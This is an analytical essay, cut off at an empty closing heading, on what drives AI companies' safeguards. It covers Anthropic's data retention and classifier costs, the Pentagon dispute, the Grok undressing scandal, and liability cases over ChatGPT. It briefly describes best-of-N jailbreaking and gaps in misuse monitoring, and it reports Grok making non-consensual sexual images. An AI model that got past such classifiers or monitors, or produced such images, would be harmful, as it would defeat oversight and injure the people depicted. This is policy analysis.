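On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to keep the prompts and answers of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offered them. The company explained in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. A system that checks each request and then discards it cannot detect the repetition. Spying and extortion campaigns can also be spread across many requests.

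The rule affected organisations that had arranged zero data retention, but not individual subscribers, whose data Anthropic already kept. The consultancy Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that using the new models overrode those agreements for traffic to those models, with no opt-out. Customers could keep the old terms by staying on older Claude models.

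According to Metz, Anthropic conceded in a report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that it could do real damage to the business, especially if competitors kept their old terms. A wish to please business customers therefore cannot explain the rule. The Responsible Scaling Policy may explain part of it, since Anthropic's 2024 plan for its stricter protections already included slower monitoring after the fact, which requires stored data. But that policy's thresholds did not cover cyberattacks, which were a large part of the reason Anthropic gave for the rule. Stored traffic might also help the company catch rivals copying its models.

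Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that by 2 September Anthropic was backing away from its data retention requirement, after businesses had complained and OpenAI had adopted zero retention for its own advanced models. OpenAI's policy gave those customers an alternative. Anthropic replaced the requirement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had designed with its customers, and began rolling out an early version on 23 November, four days after its shares started trading. Bonifacic (2026) covered the change the same day in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

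Under the new system, customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts and keep the encryption keys. Anthropic's software, which the cloud provider runs, periodically scans the records for signs of serious misuse. If it finds any, it sends the customer an alert with details of the conversations involved. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the conversations, according to Jon Turow, its head of safeguards for frontier models. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for the storage.

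If a login is stolen, this should work at least as well as the old rule, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows what its staff normally do. It would work less well if the customer were the attacker, since the customer would receive the details and Anthropic only a notice. That risk is probably small among banks and law firms. It may also be harder to spot one attacker who uses accounts at several companies when each company holds its own records.

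Anthropic accepted a larger gap until the new system was ready. In the September announcement, it said that catching the most sophisticated misuse requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", but it also offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. By its own reasoning, it would be less able to detect misuse by those customers for several months, and it probably accepted this because it wanted to keep them. Its usage policy and real-time classifiers still applied to all traffic, including that of customers with zero retention.

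It is difficult to tell how much business the rule cost, because the revenue figures don't separate its effect from those of other causes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. Growth was about 47%, after revenue more than doubled in the previous quarter. The blogger thezvi counts the data rule among the causes of the slowdown, along with unpopular models, a strong competitor in GPT-6 Astra and a possible summer lull.

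### What classifiers cost paying users

Business customers can also push a company to weaken its safeguards. When a classifier blocks a harmless request, the customer has paid for a tool that did not work. Running the classifier also takes computing power, and the seller must either absorb that cost or include it in the price.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers measured how much a safeguard increased refusals and computing. They wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, describing permitted and forbidden content, and used a language model to generate examples of each for training the classifiers. In an automated test with thousands of attempts to extract forbidden information, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers raised the share of real user traffic that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points,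 or about 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The refusals would have annoyed some customers, but the extra computing cost was probably a bigger problem. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have been reluctant to spend almost 25% more on running its models.

In the successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic researchers sharply reduced both refusals and extra computing. They used a first check that uses little computing, based partly on the model's internal signals while it processes a conversation, and passed only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. Most conversations are harmless, so the second classifier rarely runs. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and the company put the extra computing at roughly 1%.

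Anthropic measured these drawbacks on its own traffic, and it has an interest in showing that they are small. They also vary widely between customers, which the averages don't show. A classifier for biological weapons will almost never interrupt an accountant, but it could interrupt a vaccine researcher several times a day. The most affected customers may be few, but they can be valuable and have good reasons for asking. Exempting vetted users, as Anthropic did with its first weapons classifiers, avoids disputes with biology customers while keeping the safeguard in place for everyone else.

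Customers seem to mind a safeguard more when the company hides it. Two days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was changing course after criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests to the model. A downgrade is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. But users who don't know about the downgrade can't tell whether the model is weak or the company has intervened, and a business can't plan around it. Anthropic responded to this criticism within days but took almost three months to soften the data rule, though softening the rule also required a new system.

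Individual users matter even though businesses provide most of the revenue. The New Republic reported that Anthropic called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its S-1, meaning that people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it. If so, Anthropic can lose a much larger contract later when a refusal annoys someone on a cheap plan.

Business customers also complain about price, and buyers who watch their bills closely will not want to pay extra for safeguards that protect other people. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, though that story is second-hand and sounds extreme.

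### The Pentagon dispute

The US Department of Defense, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted fewer limits on Claude so that it could use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

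Neither of the main explanations fits Anthropic's refusal well. The thresholds in its framework concern what a model can do, not surveillance or a customer's choice of weapons. No law required the company to refuse, and the customer was threatening to leave. The remaining explanations are the convictions of the company's leaders, its reputation with employees and the public, and the hope that other customers would approve.

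Other demand rose afterwards. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business customers for the first time, Axios reported, using data from the corporate card company Ramp. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.56 billion in the second.

The dispute probably explains little of this, because growth was already very fast. Anthropic earned slightly more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, and two of those three months were over or nearly over before the government acted. Businesses were also adopting coding agents quickly. Some of them may have chosen Anthropic because it stood up to the Pentagon, but the Ramp figures count customers without recording their reasons. Better evidence would be a jump in new contracts just after the dispute, mostly from buyers who had not been about to sign anyway.

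The figures suggest that refusing the government did not scare off large numbers of other businesses. Even so, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions, and that its reputation with customers, partners and employees could suffer. A lawyer would advise a company to include such warnings in any case, so they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders privately expected to gain from the dispute.

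### What buyers say they weigh

Surveys could show how much safety matters to buyers, but many widely quoted ones come from investors in AI companies. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed AI suppliers in the past year, while two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers that year and found that security and cost had become more important in their choice of model.

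Both results are plausible. If few customers switch, a seller can add an unpopular safeguard without losing many of them at once, at least until contracts come up for renewal. But "security" in such a survey usually means keeping the buyer's data private. A chief information officer who ranks it highly may not be willing to pay more for a model that refuses to help strangers build weapons. The investors also benefit if readers conclude that businesses are eager, loyal buyers of AI.

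A choice experiment would be more informative. Researchers would repeatedly ask purchasing managers to choose between two offers that differed in price, ability, refusal rate and data terms, then estimate from the choices how much the managers would pay for each feature. Some offers could include protections that benefit only people outside the buyer's company, to test whether buyers would pay anything for them.

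Buyers' actions are better evidence than their survey answers. In the data-retention case, many customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that they found it difficult to use a model if the company kept their data for safety checks. Anthropic said these customers generally understood the value of the checks. The November system suggests that they were sincere, because they accepted monitoring once they controlled the records.

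### The pattern to expect

If business customers were the main reason for a company's safeguards, the safeguards would be strongest in areas a purchasing team can check before signing, such as encryption, audit logs and the terms for human review. They would differ from customer to customer, with the best terms going to buyers large enough to negotiate. A competitor's better offer would be enough to change them, even if the danger stayed the same. Safeguards that interrupted paying users would be narrow or short-lived, and those on the company's internal use of its models would be weak.

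Enterprise Frontier Safeguards fits this pattern closely, but the 30-day rule it replaced does not. Anthropic introduced that rule against its customers' wishes. When it replaced the rule, it kept the principle of storing data for safety checks but gave way on who holds the data.

Demand from business customers explains the weapons classifiers less well. These customers had little reason to ask for them, and Anthropic kept them running even for customers who had secured zero data retention. In early 2025, a classifier could add almost a quarter to the cost of running a model, so keeping it would have been a real sacrifice. At an extra cost of around 1%, a company has much less to gain by removing it, so Anthropic's continued use of classifiers in late 2026 is weaker evidence of its commitment than it would have been in early 2025.

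## Public reputation and publicity

Far more people read headlines about an AI company than sign contracts with it, and their opinion can lead the company to add safeguards in two ways. The company may act defensively, restricting its model within days of a scandal that threatens its brand. It may also hold a model back for publicity, because doing so signals that the model is powerful and the company is careful.

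### The Grok image scandal

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies to users publicly on his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photos of women to show them undressed or in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images appeared to show children. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that researchers had found Grok making thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent.

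The company restricted Grok in stages. Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, has published its own side of the sequence, and news reports fill in most of the rest:

- **5 January 2026:** Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users.
- **6 January:** Governments around the world were criticising Grok, as Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, reported.
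- **8 January:** The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the images "disgraceful" on television and promised Ofcom his full support, according to The A.V. Club's *X limits sexualized AI deepfakes to paying customers*.
- **9 January:** Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. The standalone Grok app stayed open to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X also sent Ofcom its answer by the deadline.
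- **10 and 11 January:** Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X, which could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
- **14 January:** California's attorney general announced an investigation. Late that day, xAI said it had limited image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026).
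- **26 January:** The European Commission opened its own investigation.

Ofcom opened its investigation three days after the paywall appeared, so the investigation cannot have been the cause. X may still have added the paywall because it feared an investigation.

The public and officials both put pressure on xAI in the same week, so the order of events does not show which it was responding to. Officials acted partly because people were angry, and would have made few threats otherwise. It is harder to say what xAI would have done if the public had been just as angry but no government had stepped in. The company showed little embarrassment. It answered reporters' questions with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies", and on 2 January Musk joked about a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. xAI extended its restrictions to all users only after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom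 had opened its investigation, so official pressure was probably the stronger influence on that step, though Musk may have been more worried than he let on.

The paywall covered the images that the public could see. A company protecting its brand would be likely to start there, and so would one worried about British law. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with one another, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person in private. Grok's standalone app was less visible to the public, and Ofcom could not investigate illegal images there.

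Later restrictions are better evidence of why the company acted. In October, Ofcom wrote that after it engaged with xAI in January, the company had also blocked users of the standalone app from making images of real people in revealing clothes, although Ofcom had no power to investigate such images there. The company, which has since become SpaceXAI, later stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images on the service. Its reputation matters outside Britain too, so a restriction that applies only there suggests pressure from British officials. Ofcom has an interest in taking credit, but the scope of the restriction supports its account. In October it had still not decided whether X had broken the law, so its influence came from the prospect of a penalty.

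Grok's restrictions worked worst where fewer people were looking. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok undressed photos of a Verge reporter for free when he asked it to. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters found that Grok still sometimes made sexualized images even when they warned it that the subject had not consented. A fuller copy of the Reuters article, LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, notes that Grok's public account no longer produced them in the same volume.

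Lawmakers and victims called the paywall "insulting" and "not effective", Nolan reported. Charging for the feature makes users easier to identify, but it also brings in subscriptions, so xAI had a commercial reason to prefer a paywall to a ban. Safety frameworks probably had no part in this, since they deal with catastrophic harms such as weapons and large cyberattacks.

A scandal at one company can also hurt the others. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and cause a public backlash, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Anthropic cannot prevent incidents at its rivals by adding safeguards to its own models, so concern for its reputation gives it a reason to lobby for rules that bind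 every company.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

The best-known early example of holding back a language model predates safety frameworks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs, and published samples of its writing. It released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

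OpenAI described the arrangement as an experiment in responsible disclosure, while many headlines said the model was too dangerous to release. Withholding the model made GPT-2 far more famous than an ordinary research release would have. OpenAI had little to sell at the time, but it needed money and staff, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. This does not prove that OpenAI wanted the fame when it withheld the model. Releasing the model in steps also gave researchers time to study possible abuse, which a company interested only in headlines would not have needed. The delay gave them a few months at most, because two computer science graduates published a copy of similar size in August.

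Critics see the same approach in Anthropic's warnings in 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the policy director who had explained OpenAI's 2019 decision co-wrote Anthropic's argument for a possible slowdown in June 2026, three days after the company filed confidentially for a share listing. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2. The two may have learned in 2019 that restraint attracts attention, or they may have had the same worry for seven years. Critics have also described the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview as marketing.

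OpenAI did not publish its framework until almost five years after it announced GPT-2, so a company can delay a model without one.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

In the dispute over Anthropic's next training run, the decision to delay the run is separate from the decision to publicise the delay. Anthropic had decided to delay by 26 October, when it disclosed the delay among the risk factors in its S-1. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic warned investors there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". On 30 November, Amodei included the same delay in an essay calling for legislation. He described the company's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", so he was open about wanting them to persuade people.

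According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic gave investors only one purpose for the delay, to protect its model weights from theft, while Amodei cited both security and better alignment. He may have had more room to explain, but alignment also fits better in an essay about safety than in a list of business risks.

Outsiders cannot check the start dates, which is the blogger's main complaint. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, where a commenter called Archimedes explained how the delay could be an ordinary gap between projects. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and have planned to spend the following weeks on their later training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside would expose such a trick, because Amodei had made the claim so publicly. His argument is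 stronger against an invented delay than an exaggerated one, since staff might not bother to correct their employer about a start date that was always tentative.

The delay may also matter less than it sounds. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues while the training run is delayed. He thought this was a slight underestimate. He expected a much larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in research, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the coming period of fast progress. News reports led with the six-week delay, which is easier to explain and sounds more dramatic.

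Anthropic's defenders reply that the delay was one of several costly steps. The commenter RogerDearnaley pointed to Anthropic's spending on security and the researchers it was moving to safety work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points". The blogger Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

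Outsiders could judge these costs better with regular figures. Anthropic said about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Dagens PS, a Swedish business site. If it published that figure monthly, readers could see whether the shift in staff had changed anything. Outside evaluators could also check a training schedule. The nonprofit METR spent more than two months inside Anthropic in 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

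The critics also point to timing. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of September's warnings might be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached the stock market, Dagens PS reported. Tech Trenches argues that every warning this year came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits it cannot prove anyone planned this. The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic released several models between June and November while preparing and completing a share sale, so almost any date would have been close to one of these events. The company may also have had less freedom to speak before the listing. It declined to answer questions for the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, citing the rules on what companies may say during a share offering, though those rules had not stopped Amodei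 from publishing his September essay.

Anthropic has sometimes disclosed restraint in a way that brings it little credit. In August it revealed that it had a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the same report, Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of the model's risks than in earlier reports, which makes the disclosure harder to read as a boast. On the whole, a wish for publicity explains the essay of 30 November better than it explains the delay.

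### What the share price can show

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, and it is tempting to conclude that investors rewarded the company for its caution. Economists test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return they would have expected without it. The return is the percentage change in price, and the difference is the abnormal return:

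abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Economists usually estimate the expected return from how the share moved with the whole market over a hundred or more earlier trading days. Suppose a share usually rises 1.5% when the market rises 1%, and the market rises 2% on the day of the news. The expected return is 3%, so if the share rises 15.9%, its abnormal return is 12.9 percentage points. The economist then compares the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily swings. An abnormal return of this size would be extraordinary for an electricity company's share, but much less so for one that often moves 10% in a day.

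Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the essay, too short a time to estimate their normal behaviour with any confidence. Their early swings were also very large. The shares touched $73.85 on 25 November, according to the German investor page *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), and closed at $91.88 two days later, a 24% rise before Amodei published the essay.

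The essay also coincided with index funds having to buy the shares as they joined MSCI's indexes. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported the date after the listing. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* also mentions a wider rebound in AI shares.

The timing within the day helps a little. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay 23 minutes before the market opened, so traders had a chance to react before the shares opened at $96.62, up about 5%. That was only a third of the day's rise, and the rest came while index funds were preparing to buy. But a share does not always rise when it joins an index. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined another index in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride*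 (2026).

An event study also works only if the news is a surprise. Careful investors already knew about the delay from the S-1, so they learned only a few details from the essay, such as the length of the delay and the 14-day wait.

Investors reacted very differently after Amodei's essay of Saturday 12 September, in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Musk agreed with him. The following Monday, Nvidia closed down 3.3% and its rival AMD 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* reported that a fund of chip companies lost 4.4%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 0.5%. Even if chip shares normally move twice as much as the market, the fund's expected loss was only about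 1%, so its abnormal return was about −3.4 percentage points.

Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) noted that investors were also worried about oil prices and a likely rise in interest rates that day, but those worries would have affected most companies, and Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) explained that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. The September fall is therefore stronger evidence that investors took a slowdown seriously than the November rise is evidence that they liked Anthropic's delay. Anthropic was still private in September, so there is no September reaction in its own shares to compare with the one in November.

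Anthropic's founders also have less to fear from a falling share price than most executives. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes, the Los Angeles Times reported, so other shareholders cannot replace them for making a costly decision.

### Recruits and staff as an audience

Amodei says that recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice can get rival companies interested in that practice. Zvi likes this mechanism but notes that candidates know Anthropic hires for cultural fit, so they may praise a practice that did not influence their choice. If they repeat the praise to a company they turned down, that company will overestimate how much recruits care. People who rejected Anthropic's offers would give more reliable accounts, because they have no reason to flatter it.

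Employees can see safeguards that customers and journalists cannot. An engineer at Anthropic could notice if colleagues used a new model for forbidden research during the 14-day wait. A company that needs its staff to believe in it therefore has a reason to keep even the promises that outsiders can't check. But many breaches would be visible only to a few people, who might want the research to go faster.

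Staff can also embarrass a company in public. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Dagens PS reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, supported him. Amodei published his essay four days later, but the timing alone does not show that the resignation influenced him.

### The political cost of safety positions

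Calling for caution can also make enemies. The day after Amodei's September essay, President Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces", according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. China dismissed the concerns as "fearmongering", Mint's *US market crash* reported. Anthropic had already lost federal business because it refused to loosen its limits for the Pentagon. A public call for a slowdown was a risky choice if its leaders wanted only goodwill from this administration.

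Politicians differ, though, and a position that annoys the president may please the next Congress. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing.

Anthropic's warnings had mixed results as publicity. Tech Trenches reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and that more than a hundred people joined a protest.

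A company's private lobbying is a useful check on its public position. On 16 October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Two days after the report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that part. In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may have sought weaker rules when it thought the public was not watching.

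### Signs of a reputation motive

The two routes leave different traces in a safeguard's scope, timing, exemptions and reversals:

| | Defensive route | Promotional route |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The outputs that caused the scandal, mainly where the public can see them | The newest and most powerful model, or one not yet on sale |
| Timing | Days after the story breaks | Close to a launch, a share sale or a political debate |
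| Exemptions | Private use, and groups that few people have complained about | Products that already earn money |
| Reversal | When attention moves on | When the model is ready to sell or rivals catch up |

The Grok restrictions fit the defensive column well, except that SpaceXAI applied some of them only in Britain. Anthropic's delay fits the promotional column in some respects, because it concerned an unfinished model, the company kept selling its existing ones, and Amodei publicised the delay during a debate over new laws. The first disclosure fits badly, since Anthropic listed it among the risks that might discourage investors. According to WPXI, Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Publicity would not explain an extension well, since it would further reduce Anthropic's lead and probably get less coverage than the original announcement.

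## Lawsuits and insurance

People who believe a model has harmed them can sue the company. A lawsuit puts a price on the harm, which the company can compare with the cost of a safeguard. If the safeguard is cheaper, a company that cares only about money has a reason to add it, even if its safety framework doesn't require it.

### How negligence law weighs a precaution

Many American lawsuits over accidents turn on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and harming someone as a result. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss if the accident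 happened (L). In his formula, someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the amount by which it lowers the expected loss:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose a company faces a 2% chance of a $1 billion judgment over advice its chatbot gives. A $5 million classifier that cut that chance to 1% would reduce the expected loss from $20 million to $10 million, saving the company more than the classifier cost. If the classifier cost $15 million, the company would be better off without it, and leaving it out would not be negligent under Hand's formula.

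Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, because nobody knows P for a rare accident. Judges usually ask a jury whether a reasonable company would have done more. A company worried only about lawsuits may also reach a different answer than a court would, because it counts only the harms it expects to pay for. If a victim never learns that a chatbot played a part, or cannot prove it, the company pays nothing.

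A plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness when suing for strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. But courts often still make a comparison like Hand's. In California, for example, one way to decide whether a design is defective is to weigh its dangers against its benefits and the cost of a safer design.

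### Harms too large for a company to pay

The formula gives a company the right incentive only if the company would have to pay the whole loss, L. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that someone who cannot pay for a loss in full will treat it as no larger than what they own, and so will take too little care.

In another invented example, a safeguard lowers the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.05 percentage points, and the company can pay at most $100 billion:

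value to society = 0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million

value to the company = 0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

If the safeguard costs $200 million, society gains far more than it spends, but the company loses $150 million. Fear of lawsuits will therefore not persuade the company to build it. The gap between society's gain and the company's grows with the size of the harm, so liability explains safeguards against ordinary accidents better than safeguards against catastrophes.

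The $100 billion ceiling is not far from Anthropic's money on hand, which the blogger thezvi put at $131 billion in his reading of the S-1. Shareholders could also lose the value of the business, which estimates before the listing put at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, as The New Republic reported. An executive who cares about the share price would therefore count more than the cash, and for a company of that size the shortfall may begin at a much higher figure. But a severe pandemic could cost many trillions, and most victims would struggle to trace it to one conversation with one model.

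Hindustan Times quoted David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, as saying that Anthropic could face the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits" if its warnings come true. In the same article, John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, explained that Anthropic's disclosures limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes, but that product liability is a different matter. Describing a danger can protect a company against its shareholders, but injured people who never read the prospectus can still sue. Disclosure therefore cannot fully replace safeguards, even for a company concerned only with its legal costs.

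### Industry custom and safeguards added after an accident

Hand also wrote a leading opinion on how far following industry practice protects a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand still ruled against the owners, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

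Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a company that follows it can still lose a lawsuit. A company that does less than its competitors is in a worse position. If one chatbot company checks its users' ages or alerts parents to a crisis, a family suing another company can cite those steps to show they were practical. Safeguards can spread through an industry this way even if no regulator asks for them. A company's own past practice can also count against it if it removed a protection it once had.

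Companies that add a safeguard after an accident may also worry that a jury will treat it as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this worry by barring plaintiffs in federal court from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a product defect. Plaintiffs can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was possible when the company denies it. Without such a rule, a company might leave a danger in place because fixing it would help plaintiffs.

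California's rule is narrower. It covers negligence but not strict product liability, which the state's supreme court excluded in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT is in a California state court and includes both kinds of claim, so if it reaches trial, the plaintiffs may be able to tell the jury about safeguards OpenAI added later.

These rules also affect how companies explain new safeguards. A cautious lawyer would advise a company not to say that it added a safeguard in response to a particular death. An announcement that doesn't mention a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the lawsuit did not influence the decision.

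### Raine v. OpenAI and ChatGPT's parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks later, while several government offices were also pressing chatbot companies about children:

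- **Some time before September 2025:** OpenAI began building tools for families, according to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which it published after the lawsuit and which gives no date beyond "earlier this year".
- **25 August 2025:** Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. My Privacy Blog reports that they warned 11 companies they would "answer for it" if their products harmed children.
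- **26 August:** The Raines sued, according to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, though Philstar Life puts the filing a day earlier. In OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), dated the same day, the company said "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to share its plans sooner than it intended.
- **2 September:** OpenAI promised parental controls within a month.
- **5 September:** The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about the safety of young users.
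- **11 September:** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.
- **29 September:** OpenAI launched the controls, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).
- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI launched a separate version for users it believes are aged 13 to 17 (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026)).

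OpenAI's wording suggests that it started this work before the Raines sued. The company has an interest in giving that impression, but an earlier start is plausible because five weeks would have been a short time to design linked accounts, alerts and a team of reviewers from nothing. The lawsuit and its publicity probably affected the timing more than the idea. OpenAI came close to admitting this when it said it was publishing its plans early because of recent cases.

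Unlike the Raines, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have obstructed OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business, which a nonprofit controlled. In its launch announcement, OpenAI named both attorneys general among the people who had informed its approach but did not mention the Raines. The FTC's orders came after OpenAI had promised the controls, so they cannot explain the promise, though they may have discouraged delay.

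OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set quiet hours and turn off features such as memory. One of them has to invite the other, and the parent is notified if the teenager ends the link. If OpenAI's systems detect signs of self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and may alert the parent. This arrangement would appeal to a company worried about lawsuits, because it creates a record of care and gives parents part of the responsibility. Concern for at-risk teenagers alone might have led a company to put strict default settings first, since the families who most need help may never link their accounts. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was also building a system to estimate users' ages and apply such defaults.

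The controls did not prevent further lawsuits. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents of Habib, who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT did not alert them or the authorities after he asked about ending his life. They want the court to keep children off ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety.

### What the lawsuits claim about motive

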